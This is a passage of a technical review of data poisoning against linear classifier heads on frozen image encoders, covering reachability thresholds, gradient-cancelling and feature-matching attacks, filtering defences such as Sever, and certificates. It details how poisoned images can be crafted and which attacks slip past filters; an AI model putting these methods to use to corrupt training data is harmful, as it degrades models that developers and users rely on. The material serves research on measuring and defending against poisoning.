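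Someone making an adversarial input can often succeed with whichever large movement needs the smallest input change, so they can use the sensitive direction. A poisoner with a chosen target needs a specific combination of movements, say 5 in that direction and 1 in the other. An image change of 0.5 lets them complete the first movement, but they still miss the target by 1. If the allowed change doubles to 1, they still miss by about 0.91. Both observations could therefore be true of the same encoder.

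Gradient cancelling depends on the combined gradient of all the poison, so individual misses might not matter if they averaged out. But if the encoder is insensitive in the same feature directions for most images, the misses would tend to add up and the combined gradient would be wrong too.

This account is a hypothesis that Lu and colleagues' results do not establish. The approximation also holds only for small changes. In the example, the figure of 10 means that no small change will reach the target, but the target might be easier to reach than that figure suggests with a larger change or a different starting image. Lu and colleagues did find that the search went better when they started from the clean image whose features were nearest to the target.

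The target might also lie outside φ(Γ), or the search might have failed to find an acceptable image that maps to it. To test the sensitivity explanation, researchers could compute J at the finished poisoned images and check whether the remaining errors lie mostly in the insensitive directions. They could also choose targets by running acceptable images through the encoder, which guarantees that a solution exists, and see whether the search still fails to reach them. If the remaining errors then lay mainly along sensitive directions, the search method would be a more likely cause than the encoder.

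### Filtering as a smaller feasible set

A filter shrinks the attacker's feasible set from Γ to Γ ∩ F, where F is the set of examples that pass it. Koh and colleagues describe a common approach in which the developer discards, say, the most unusual 5% of each class and trains on the rest.

Two simple filters use the average position, or centroid, of each class. Write m for the centroid of the class that an example is labelled with, m′ for the centroid of the other class, and z for the example's position. The filters keep examples that satisfy

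Sphere: ‖z − m‖ ≤ r

Slab: |⟨z − m, m − m′⟩| ≤ s

The sphere filter limits an example's distance from the centroid in every direction, while the slab filter limits it only along the line between the two centroids. Suppose m = (0, 0), m′ = (4, 0), r = 3 and s = 8. An example at (0, 100) has a slab score of zero and passes the slab filter, but the sphere filter discards it. An example at (2.9, 0) passes the sphere filter, but its slab score is 11.6, so the slab filter discards it.

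Suya and colleagues applied both filters together to three datasets and measured the test error of a linear classifier. One of the datasets, Dogfish, contains photographs of dogs and fish.

| Dataset and poison ratio | Error without filters, clean → poisoned | Error with filters, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Enron, 3% | 2.9% → 34.8% | 3.2% → 28.8% |
| Dogfish, 3% | 0.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 5.5% |
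| Handwritten 1s and 7s, 10% | 1.2% → 8.9% | 2.4% → 3.4% |

On Enron, the filters removed only about a fifth of the damage and left the spam classifier badly degraded. On the digits, they removed most of the damage, although the error on clean data doubled. Suya and colleagues speculate that the filters help by shrinking the feasible set along the direction that matters for classification, and their measurements fit this idea.

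Koh and colleagues had also found Enron hard to protect. With filters in place, 3% poison raised the error from 3% to 24%. The older attacks they tested could not get past the same filters, because their designers had not accounted for filtering. A filter that stops a known attack may therefore be much less effective against an attacker who treats the filter as a constraint.

Filtering also helps less when the poison stays within the range of the clean data. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested Sever, a defence that discards examples with unusual gradients, on a linear classifier for all ten handwritten digits. At a poison ratio of 3%, poison with no range limit lowered accuracy by 22.79 points without Sever and 12.81 with it. When they clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, it lowered accuracy by 11.28 points without Sever and 9.66 with it.

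How well the filter works also depends on the data used to set it up. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that, for the 1s and 7s, a filter using the true centroids would keep the error to about 7% at most, even with 30% poison. When the filter estimated the centroids from the poisoned data, their attack shifted the centroids and raised the error to 40%. They could still certify this dataset as resilient to 5% poison or less. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes that the defender sets up the filter with a separate clean dataset that the attacker can't reach, which keeps F fixed. For a developer with a frozen encoder, a few trusted images per class might be enough to estimate a rough centroid.

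### Filtering the features

A developer can run the same kinds of filter on the encoder's outputs. This can catch poison that a person would miss, such as an image that looks like a frog but has features far from those of other frogs. It won't catch a strange-looking image whose features are ordinary for its label, but that image affects the head in the same way as a clean example with the same features.

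A bigger problem is poison that stays within the threshold. Suppose each of the 512 features varies independently around its class average with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean image is then about √512 ≈ 22.6 from the centroid, because many small differences add up. A sphere filter with a radius of 24 would keep about 97% of clean images, but it would also accept a vector that matches the class average in 511 features and is 24 standard deviations away in the last.

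An attacker who can insert any vector could use that gap directly, but one limited to images could use it only if some acceptable image had such lopsided features. The encoder may therefore block an attack here that the filter allows. Adding a slab filter helps if the lopsided direction lies along the line between the class centroids.

Filters that look for isolated points can miss poisoned examples that are clustered together. One filter that Koh and colleagues tested discards examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Six poisoned examples with identical features each have five neighbours at distance zero, so all six pass, however far they are from the clean data. A sphere filter with trusted centroids would catch that cluster if it were far enough away.

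Any filter on the features also relies on a sound encoder. If someone has tampered with the encoder so that certain harmful images get ordinary features, those images will pass the filter.

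## How far poisoned data can move a head on fixed features

Results proved for linear models also apply to a linear head on a frozen encoder, with the features φ(x) in place of the input x. Some of these results show that no possible attack can produce a bad head, which no experiment can establish.

### When clean and poisoned gradients cancel

Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular bad weights w, the target parameters. Training settles only where the average gradient of the loss is zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu therefore call w reachable if some allowed poison ν, making up a share λ of the training set, satisfies

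(1 − λ) g(μ) + λ g(ν) = 0

where g(μ) and g(ν) are the average gradients of the clean data and the poison at w. Dividing by 1 − λ gives g(μ) + ε g(ν) = 0. The attacker can't change g(μ), so the poison needs an average gradient of −g(μ)/ε. At ε = 0.03, that is 33 times as long as the clean gradient and points the opposite way.

With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, poison often can't supply such a gradient. Write the labels as −1 and +1, and let t = y⟨w, φ(x)⟩ be an example's margin, which is positive when w classifies the example correctly. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and the inner product of its gradient with w is

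−t / (1 + e^t)

This is the rate at which the example's loss would change if all the weights grew in proportion. For a confident bad head, the clean average is positive, because larger weights would increase the loss on its many mistakes. The poison's average must then be negative, so the poison must include examples that the bad head classifies correctly. But the loss flattens out on such examples as their margin grows. The rate is never below about −0.278, its value at t ≈ 1.28, so the average over any batch of poison can't be either.

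Cancellation therefore requires ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ ≤ 0.278 ε, which gives the reachability threshold:

τ = max( ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ / 0.278, 0 )

If the inner product is 0.014, τ is about 0.05, and an attacker with a poison ratio below 5% cannot make w a resting point of training. Computing τ requires only the clean data and the target, not training.

Above the threshold, copies of a single poisoned example are enough if the attacker may use any feature vector. Lu, Kamath and Yu choose a feature vector in the direction of g(μ), so that the example's gradient points the opposite way, and adjust the vector's length until the two cancel. An attacker limited to images may have no image with those features. The head's constant term is also an obstacle because it acts like an extra feature fixed at 1 for every example. For a real head, the attacker therefore can't reach the target with a poison ratio below τ, and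 may not be able to reach it even with a ratio above τ.

A three-point dataset in the same paper shows where the threshold comes from. The points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with positive labels on the outer two and a negative label on the middle one. The best logistic classifier ignores position and predicts "positive" everywhere, with a constant of ln 2, the logarithm of the two-to-one odds. Doubling the constant to ln 4 changes no prediction, but it raises the odds to four to one. To reach those odds, the attacker must add two positive points to the three clean ones, so τ for this target is about 0.67.

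### More than two classes

For a head with c classes, Lu, Kamath and Yu derive a similar threshold:

τ(c) = max( ⟨W, G(μ)⟩ / κ(c), 0 )

G(μ) is the table of average clean gradients, with one entry for each weight, and the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The constant κ(c) solves κe^κ = (c − 1)/e and is 0.278 for two classes, 1.10 for ten and about 3.15 for 200. With ten classes, an inner product of 0.014 therefore gives a threshold of only 1.3%.

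This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The ten-class head on a ResNet-18 has 5,130 trainable numbers, so cancellation requires satisfying 5,130 equations, and τ(10) checks only one combination of them. In their experiments, Lu, Kamath and Yu used the two-class formula even for ten classes because it predicted the results better. The larger values it gives are a rule of thumb, not a proven limit.

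### What happens below the threshold

Lu, Kamath and Yu first tested the threshold on four clusters of 50 points in two dimensions, using target heads that got every example wrong. Their attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% only once ε reached the target's τ.

In one experiment on handwritten digits, the clean ten-class linear classifier had 92.35% accuracy, and the target was 70.87 points worse. The threshold poison ratio for reaching that target, τ, was 1.15 by the two-class formula and would be about 0.29 by the ten-class formula. Retraining with a poison ratio ε of 1.15 lowered accuracy by 69.66 points, nearly the full drop. But a ratio of 0.03, far below either threshold, still lowered accuracy by about 23 points, and a ratio of 0.1 lowered it by about 64. Below the threshold, training ends at a different head, which may also perform badly. A high τ for one target is therefore little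 evidence of a developer's overall safety.

An attacker can also choose an easier target. Halving every parameter of a linear head leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it less confident, which lowers τ. For the digit classifier, halving the target lowered the two-class τ from 1.15 to 0.54, and 3% poison then caused a drop of 44 points instead of 23. At ε = 1, the halved target led to a drop of 79.55 points, so retraining produced a head worse than the target.

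As a target head shrinks towards zero, so does its threshold τ. The threshold therefore protects against bad heads that make high-confidence predictions, but hardly protects against those that make low-confidence ones, unless something also limits the features the attacker can use.

### Frozen and end-to-end training compared

If the encoder is trainable, its weights u become part of the target, and Lu, Kamath and Yu's condition gains a second line:

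Head: G_W(μ) + ε G_W(ν) = 0

Encoder: G_u(μ) + ε G_u(ν) = 0

Freezing the encoder removes the second line, which helps the attacker. With a ResNet-18, this leaves 5,130 equations out of roughly 11 million. The 1,500 poisoned images in the running CIFAR-10 example contain about 4.6 million adjustable pixel values, which is far more than the number of equations for the head but less than half the number for the encoder. This count alone proves nothing, because the equations are nonlinear and pixel values have limits, but it suggests why exact cancellation is much harder when the whole network trains.

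Freezing the encoder also limits the attacker, who can only target heads on the existing features. An end-to-end attacker could aim for an encoder that mixes up the classes. The poison must also come from φ(Γ), the features that the frozen encoder gives feasible images. In end-to-end training, the poison has to work with the features the target encoder produces, and the attacker might choose a target encoder that gives feasible images more harmful features.

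The equations don't settle which effect is larger. In either case, poison can do damage without exact cancellation. Lu, Kamath and Yu's attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained end to end on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 points with 3% poison, even though the target's two-class τ was 1.29. When Lu and colleagues used gradient cancelling against frozen encoders, it succeeded only when the images were unconstrained, so the shortage of suitable features in φ(Γ) can matter more than the smaller number of equations.

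#### Why convexity makes the outcome predictable

A zero gradient at the attacker's target is stronger evidence that training will end there for a head than for a whole network. End-to-end training can stop at many different points, and the one it reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. An attacker could therefore make the gradient zero at the target and still see training end somewhere else.

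Because the head's training problem is convex, any head with zero gradient has the lowest possible training loss. If the developer adds a small penalty on large weights, there is only one such head, and every properly converged run reaches it. An attacker whose poisoned data makes the gradient exactly zero at a target head can therefore be confident, before training starts, that the developer will end up with that head.

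The developer benefits from the same predictability. If a head is unreachable at a given ε, no training run at that ε can converge to it, whatever the random seed. The developer can also retrain without a suspicious batch and attribute any change in the head to that batch.

The penalty also raises the threshold. If the training objective includes (ρ/2)‖w‖², then ρ‖w‖² is added to the inner product in the formula for τ. With ρ = 0.001 and weights of length 5, this adds 0.025, which raises a positive τ by about nine percentage points. But a strong penalty can lower accuracy on clean data.

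### Why limits on the features matter

When ⟨w, g(μ)⟩ is negative, scaling up w would lower the clean loss. The poison must offset this effect to hold the head at w, which requires examples that w misclassifies. The logistic loss on a misclassified example keeps rising almost in proportion to the size of the mistake. If features can be arbitrarily large, a few extreme examples can therefore provide as large an offset as the attacker needs, so any positive share of poison is enough.

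*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a related proof that one sufficiently strong poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in a linear classifier. Heads that predict a number, such as a patient's age, are even more exposed if they train with squared error. Lu, Kamath and Yu show that any positive share of poison can move such a head to any target when the poisoned inputs and labels can take any value. In their two-dimensional test, the poisoned points lay farther from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

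Now suppose that every feasible example has a margin between −2 and 2 at the target. The largest push from any one example is 2 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 1.76. If the clean inner product is −0.1, the attacker needs

ε ≥ 0.1 / 1.76 ≈ 0.057

or a share λ of at least about 5.4%. If margins could run from −10 to 10, a ratio of about 1% would satisfy the same condition. An encoder that scales every feature vector to length one imposes this kind of limit, because the margin cannot exceed the length of w (leaving aside the constant term). Weights of length 2 give exactly the range from −2 to 2.

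Limits on the features also limit how much an attacker can gain by shrinking the target head. Suppose that clean examples have an average margin of −1 under a bad head, and the best feasible poison has a margin of 10. If the head shrinks a hundredfold, these margins become −0.01 and 0.1. For margins this small, −t / (1 + e^t) is close to −t/2, so the clean average is about 0.005 and each poisoned example can offset at most about 0.05. The attacker therefore needs a ratio of poisoned to clean examples of at least about 10%, and shrinking the head further doesn't change this. If the poison could reach a margin of 100 under the original head, the minimum would be about 1%.

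The three-point dataset has the same property. Lu, Kamath and Yu calculate that any positive amount of poison could halve the constant, which is ln 2 on the clean data, but their poison scales up the constant feature along with the position. In an ordinary classifier that feature stays at 1, so halving the constant requires changing the odds from 2:1 to about 1.41:1. This takes about 0.41 extra negative points for every three clean points, or ε ≈ 0.14.

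### A bound that covers every target

Each threshold concerns one target, and checking every bad head is impractical. Suya and colleagues instead bound the error that any poison can cause. Their bound uses the head that the developer would have trained on clean data alone. The projected size of the feasible set is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that this clean head gives to any feasible example. The bound is

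error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × ℓ(size)

where "clean loss" is the clean head's average loss on clean data, and ℓ(s) is the loss on an example that lies s on the wrong side of the boundary. For the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − t), ℓ(s) = 1 + s.

The proof takes four steps:

1. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so the poisoned head's error is at most its average loss on clean data.
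2. Adding ε times its loss on the poison can only increase the total, because losses are never negative.
3. The poisoned head minimises this total, so the clean head's total is at least as large.
4. The clean head's loss on any poisoned example is at most ℓ(size).

With a clean loss of 0.05 and ε = 0.03, a size of 10 gives a bound of 0.05 + 0.03 × 11 = 0.38, and a size of 2 gives 0.05 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.14. These are upper bounds, and the real damage may be much lower. Once the size exceeds 14, the bound is above 50%, which makes it almost uninformative for a two-class problem.

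The last step of the proof requires the clean head's boundary to pass through the feasible set. If every feasible example scored between 5 and 7, the size would be 2, but an example with the wrong label could lie 7 from the boundary. Suya and colleagues state this condition and expect it to hold in practice, because the clean examples are usually feasible.

For a frozen encoder, the exact size depends on φ(Γ), which is hard to map. A developer can instead compute an upper bound from a box that contains φ(Γ), by multiplying each feature's range in the box by the absolute value of its weight and adding the products. For example, two features with ranges of 1 and 3 and weights of 2 and −1 give a bound of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5.

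#### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues used these ideas to explain why the same attacks do far more damage on some datasets than on others. They trained linear classifiers with the hinge loss, added 3% poison and recorded the damage from the best of several attacks. They also measured the gap between the two classes' average scores and divided it separately by the spread of scores within the classes and by the projected size. They reasoned that higher ratios should mean less damage.

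| Dataset | Clean error | Added error (points) | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

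Low error on clean data does not reliably mean that a classifier resists poisoning. The researchers created Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of Enron emails nearest the decision boundary. The classifier then made almost no mistakes on clean data, but poisoning did as much damage as before. The classifier for the Adult dataset got about a fifth of clean examples wrong, and poisoning raised its error only slightly.

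The two ratios do better, but neither is sufficient alone, since Dogfish has a larger gap relative to its spread than the 4s and 9s, yet suffers slightly more. The evidence is also limited, because three of the seven rows come from one collection of digits and two from Enron. Suya and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation, but when they varied one factor and held the other fixed in a preliminary test on the 1s and 7s, the damage changed gradually with the factor they varied.

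### Better features can make poisoning harder

A good encoder tends to move the classes apart, so these results suggest it should also make the head harder to poison. Suya and colleagues tested this in their experiment with trucks and ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and saved copies at successive epochs (passes through the training data). They also trained LeNet, a much smaller and older network. They froze each encoder and trained a linear head on its features.

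As the encoders improved, both ratios rose and the poison added less error. The added error had a correlation of −0.98 with each ratio. The conclusions were similar when the encoders had never seen trucks or ships during pretraining, a setup closer to how developers use public encoders.

The correlation is not decisive, because most of the encoders were versions of a single network at different stages of training, and anything else that improves during training would also correlate with lower damage. The experiment also covered only one pair of classes, known attacks and clean encoders. The ratios are still useful to a developer, who can calculate both before any attack, given an estimate of the feasible set.

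The Lethal Dose Conjecture is a similar idea for targeted attacks. As Suya and colleagues explain it, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the chosen test input correctly. If good frozen features cut n from 5,000 to 50, the tolerable number would rise a hundredfold. This remains a conjecture, and n is usually unknown. Suya and colleagues also warn that the conjecture can overstate the power of attackers who only add examples and aim to lower overall accuracy.

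### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no poison within a stated budget can change a result, such as one prediction, or lower accuracy below a stated level. It therefore also covers future attacks that stay within the budget.

#### Computing the exact worst case

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates the worst case exactly for small models. It writes the attacker's choices, every step of gradient descent and the final test as one optimisation problem. Some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether the attacker changes a particular example.

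A solver then searches for poisoned datasets, each of which gives a lower bound on the worst harm an attacker can cause. It also solves relaxed versions of the problem, which give an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the solver has found an attack and proved that none is worse. If it runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate.

The proof applies to one set of starting weights and one order of the training data. All the tested models had a single linear layer, and the training sets had 80 to 320 examples. Each problem had a one-hour time limit on eight processor threads.

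One of these tests closely resembles a head on a frozen encoder. The data were 100 points forming two interlocking crescents, and a fixed polynomial formula turned each point's two coordinates into nine features for a linear classifier. The solver proved the exact worst case for up to five changed labels. With six or more, it ran out of time and gave only an upper limit. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion to choose six.

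Exact certification is still a long way from handling a linear head on a frozen ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples and 5,130 trainable parameters. Freezing the encoder simplifies the problem if the attacker can change only labels, because the developer can compute the features in advance and leave the encoder out of the optimization program. If the attacker can change pixels, the program has to describe the encoder as well, or replace φ(Γ), the set of features the attacker can produce, with a simpler set that contains it.

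#### Looser certificates

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) gives up exactness to cover any model trained with common gradient-based methods. Sosnin and colleagues explain that certification methods of this kind track a range of possible weights through each training step. The ranges can become so wide that the method guarantees nothing. On their datasets, existing methods certified an accuracy of 0%, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small training sets.

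Another approach divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a vote. An added example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the leading class wins by 1,800 votes to 1,000, overturning the result takes at least 400 added examples.

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested this defence, called Deep Partition Aggregation, with 3,000 linear classifiers on handwritten digits and a poison ratio of 0.008. It cut the damage from 8.25 points to 4.21 and certified about 49% of the test images. Accuracy without poison fell from 92.35% to 89.97%. The classifiers used raw pixels, but the method should suit frozen encoders, since thousands of heads can share one set of stored features.

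Nearest-neighbour classifiers allow an even simpler certificate. Suppose eight of a test image's nine nearest stored examples have the correct label. Each added example can push out at most one of them, so after three additions the correct label still wins by five votes to four. This holds whatever features the poisoned examples have, as long as the encoder is sound and stays frozen. *FCert* (2024) addresses certified robustness in a closely related setting, few-shot classification with foundation models, where the developer has only a few labelled examples per class.

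Even with larger datasets, a prediction can depend on a small share of the training labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) measures what share of the labels an attacker must change to make a linear classifier give one test point the label the attacker wants. The average was as low as 3% in some experiments. The paper does not assume that the attacker knows the developer's training procedure.

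Training fewer parameters doesn't always give a stronger certificate. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents a method for certifying the outputs of language models. Fine-tuning only part of each model made the method substantially faster but weakened its guarantees.

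## Lowering overall accuracy through a frozen encoder

Theory can bound the damage any attacker could do to a linear head, but measuring the damage that actual images cause requires experiments. Lu and colleagues ran them on several frozen encoders, comparing normal-looking poisoned images with images whose pixel values were unrestricted and with features inserted directly into the head's training data.

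### The two main tasks

The same-dataset task uses the ResNet-18 encoder, which the researchers pretrained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, a contrastive-learning method. The transfer task uses the ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on ImageNet, with the CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels. Without poison, accuracy is 89.71% on the same-dataset task and 93.03% on the transfer task.

For each attack, the researchers added poisoned images to the 50,000 clean ones, trained a new head for 100 epochs and measured its accuracy on the 10,000 untouched test images. Unless stated otherwise, the poison ratio is 0.03, or 1,500 poisoned images. The results don't cover an attacker who can also mislabel images.

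### Two direct attacks

Poison affects the loss on clean data only by changing the trained head. Total gradient descent ascent (TGDA) estimates that change. Let L₁ be the loss on clean data that the attacker wants to raise, and L₂ the developer's training loss on clean and poisoned data together. A small change in the poison ν then changes L₁ at the rate

−(∂²L₂/∂ν∂W) (∂²L₂/∂W²)⁻¹ (∂L₁/∂W)

The first factor is the poison's effect on the training gradient. The second converts that effect into a shift of the trained head, and the third is the effect of that shift on the clean loss.

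For example, suppose the head is a single weight w. The clean data contribute (w − 1)²/2 to the training loss, and a poisoned value v contributes 0.03(w − v)²/2. The first factor is −0.03 and the second is 1/1.03, so raising v by 1 raises the trained weight by about 0.029. If the attacker's loss has a slope of 2 at that weight, the attacker's loss rises by about 0.058.

TGDA alternates between changing the poison to raise L₁ and training the head to lower L₂. On the same-dataset task it lowered accuracy only to 85.43%, even with no limits on pixel values. One likely reason is that a well-trained head starts near a minimum of the clean loss, where the gradient ∂L₁/∂W is close to zero and gives the attacker little information about how to change the poison.

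Gradient cancelling avoids this problem because the attacker chooses a low-accuracy target head in advance. Lu and colleagues made one by taking a single large step from the clean head in a direction that raises its loss, which lowered accuracy to 53.15%. Retraining on poison made for that target, with no limits on the poison's pixel values, gave 60.17% accuracy.

The researchers then limited both attacks by clipping the poison to the range of the clean data and penalising its squared distance from the original images. Accuracy fell only to 87.21% with gradient cancelling and 87.52% with TGDA.

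### An attack in three stages

Because the limited problem was hard to solve directly, Lu and colleagues split it up by treating the poisoned features, ζ, as separate from the poisoned images, ν. The attacker then wants to minimise

½‖G(μ) + G(ζ)‖² + (γ/2)‖φ(ν) − ζ‖² + (β/2)‖ν − μ′‖²

where G is the gradient at the target head and μ′ now stands for the clean images that the poison starts from. The first term is small when the poisoned features cancel the clean gradient. The second is small when the images have those features, and the third when the images look like the originals. The constants γ and β set how much the last two terms count.

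The attack first chooses a target head, as before. It then minimises the first term alone, as if the attacker could insert features directly. At ε = 0.03 this worked almost perfectly, giving a retrained head with 53.10% accuracy.

The last stage is to find images with those features. Using a decoder to produce the images lowered accuracy only to 85.49%. Feature matching, which adjusts the pixels directly, did better. It adapts feature collision, a method for getting one chosen image misclassified. Each step changes the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the target, then moves the image part of the way back towards the clean original:

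ν ← (ν + ηβμ′) / (1 + ηβ)

With the initial step size η = 0.1, the image moves back by about 2.4% of its distance from the original when β = 0.25, and by about 0.5% when β = 0.05. After 2,000 steps, the poison made with β = 0.25 lowered accuracy to 83.41%. The weaker settings, β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, lowered it to 77.24% and 75.34% but left visible noise. The 83.41% figure is therefore the most relevant to an attacker who has to submit ordinary pictures.

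### What each constraint costs the attacker

| What the attacker inserts | Method | Accuracy, same dataset | Accuracy, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 89.71% | 93.03% |
| Any features | Gradient cancelling | 53.10% | 50.01% |
| Images with any pixel values | Gradient cancelling | 60.17% | 53.68% |
| Images with any pixel values | TGDA | 85.43% | 87.84% |
| Images held near clean ones | Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 83.41% | 71.50% |
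| Images held near clean ones | Decoder | 85.49% | 87.92% |
| Images held near clean ones | Gradient cancelling | 87.21% | 88.63% |
| Images held near clean ones | TGDA | 87.52% | 89.71% |

On the same-dataset task, the small amount of poison barely limits the attacker, since 1,500 freely chosen feature vectors are enough to bring training very close to the target head. Requiring the poison to be images leaves accuracy about 7 points higher, at 60.17% instead of 53.10%, even when the pixels can take any value. Requiring those images to be valid and look normal leaves accuracy another 27 points higher under gradient cancelling.

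Some of those 27 points are due to a poor search. Feature matching works under similar limits and does 3.8 points more damage, so gradient cancelling had missed more effective poison. The remaining gap of about 23 points is best read as an upper estimate of how much the image constraints reduce the damage, because a better search might narrow it further.

A drop of 6.3 points means the head misclassifies 1,659 of the 10,000 test images instead of 1,029, or about 61% more. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably notice, but one training on a new dataset may have no clean result to compare with.

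Adding more poison strengthened the attack only slightly at first. Feature matching with β = 0.25 lowered accuracy by 7.38 points at ε = 0.1, about one point more than at ε = 0.03. The drop reached 13.56 points at ε = 0.5 and 20.54 at ε = 1.

The ranking of the attacks changes if the developer filters the data. *SaTML Rebuttal* tested Sever, a defence that discards examples with unusual gradients, on the same-dataset task.

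| Poison | Drop without Sever (points) | Drop with Sever (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, no limits | 29.54 | 1.10 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | 3.39 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 5.60 |
| Gradient cancelling, with limits | 2.50 | 1.30 |

Sever removed nearly all the damage from the most powerful attack but little of the damage from feature matching at β = 0.25. An attacker who expects such a filter would therefore do better with subtle poison. The test favoured the developer in one respect, because Sever discarded exactly as many examples as the attacker had added, a number a real developer wouldn't know.

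### A few abnormal images in the transfer task

The transfer result for feature matching, 71.50%, looks much worse for the developer than the same-dataset result, but most of the extra damage came from 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images (12%). These images had pixel values outside the normal range despite the penalty. When Lu and colleagues removed them, accuracy rose to 85.82%, which eliminated about two-thirds of the total damage.

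Relaxing the penalty to β = 0.1 lowered accuracy further, to 59.58%, but also produced 274 abnormal images. Without them, accuracy was 86.38%, so the attack did slightly less damage than the one with the stricter penalty.

The figures after removal are more realistic, but they may still slightly understate the threat. An attacker could clip the abnormal images to the valid range instead of having them removed, and the clipped images might do some harm.

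### Other encoders and datasets

The main experiments use only CIFAR-10 as the downstream dataset, but the paper's appendix adds two more encoders and two more datasets. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at ε = 0.03. The feature-matching figures are for β = 0.25 with abnormal images removed.

| Encoder and downstream data | Clean accuracy | Any features | Any pixel values | Gradient cancelling with limits | Feature matching |
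|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 43.02 | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 46.51 | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 42.99 | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 37.99 | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 50.00 | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes. PatchCamelyon contains images of lymph-node tissue, and the head has to detect cancer that has spread there. The vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, was a ViT-base pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo v3.

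In every row, inserted features and unlimited images lower accuracy drastically, normal-looking images lower it far less, and feature matching beats gradient cancelling under limits. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single network design or pretraining method.

Similar drops in accuracy can multiply the error rate by different amounts, though. For the vision transformer, a drop of 6.33 points raises the error rate almost sevenfold, from 1.10% to 7.43%. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a slightly larger drop only doubles it.

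### Is transfer easier to poison?

Lu and colleagues conclude that transfer learning is more vulnerable than training a head on the pretraining dataset. Every attack in the main comparison did more damage on the transfer task, and they suggest that the shift from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 largely explains this. They also point to PatchCamelyon, which looks much less like ImageNet and is where normal-looking poison lowered accuracy the most.

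The direction of the result is consistent, but the explanation is less certain. The two main tasks differ in pretraining data, but also in network, number of features, pretraining method and image size. An enlarged image has 49 times as many pixel values as the original, which could give an attacker more freedom if the developer accepts images of that size. A fairer test would pretrain the same network in the same way on each pretraining dataset and then train heads on the same data.

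The target heads also differ between the two tasks. Directly inserted features lowered accuracy by 43.02 points on the transfer task and 36.61 on the same-dataset task. Once abnormal images were removed, feature matching achieved about 17% of that drop on both tasks, while gradient cancelling under limits achieved about 10% on transfer and 7% on the same dataset. Much of the difference between the tasks may therefore come from how inaccurate the chosen heads were.

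The PatchCamelyon head separated only two classes, was trained on 5,000 images and had a clean accuracy of 79%. Classes that overlap in feature space tend to be easier to poison, as Suya and colleagues found for linear classifiers, and such overlap could matter as much here as the unfamiliar subject. CIFAR-100 also differs from ImageNet, yet its accuracy fell by 6.69 points, close to the 6.30-point drop on the same-dataset task.

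Even if transfer is more vulnerable, a developer shouldn't necessarily avoid it. With valid images, the poisoned ImageNet encoder still gave 85.82% accuracy, compared with 83.41% for the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoder, because its clean accuracy was higher.

### Are frozen encoders harder to poison?

Lu and colleagues also conclude that feasible poison is much harder to construct for a frozen encoder than for end-to-end training. They note that limits on the images reduced the damage from gradient cancelling by about 27 points with a frozen encoder, compared with about 10 points in the earlier end-to-end experiments.

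The comparison isn't like for like. Lu, Kamath and Yu earlier tested clipping on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the reduction of about 10 points matches their result for a linear classifier on raw pixels, which has no encoder to train. Their small convolutional network is a better example of end-to-end training, and clipping reduced the damage to it from 9.55 points to 5.87. The earlier experiments also used clipping alone, whereas the frozen-encoder experiments added a penalty for distance from the original images.

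On CIFAR-10, a comparison without limits gave the opposite result. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by 13.73 points for a ResNet-18 trained end to end and by 29.54 points for a head trained on a frozen ResNet-18. The target models again differed, with drops of 21.69 and 36.56 points respectively. The attack therefore achieved about 63% of the target drop end to end and 81% with the encoder frozen, which is consistent with a head having fewer equations to satisfy.

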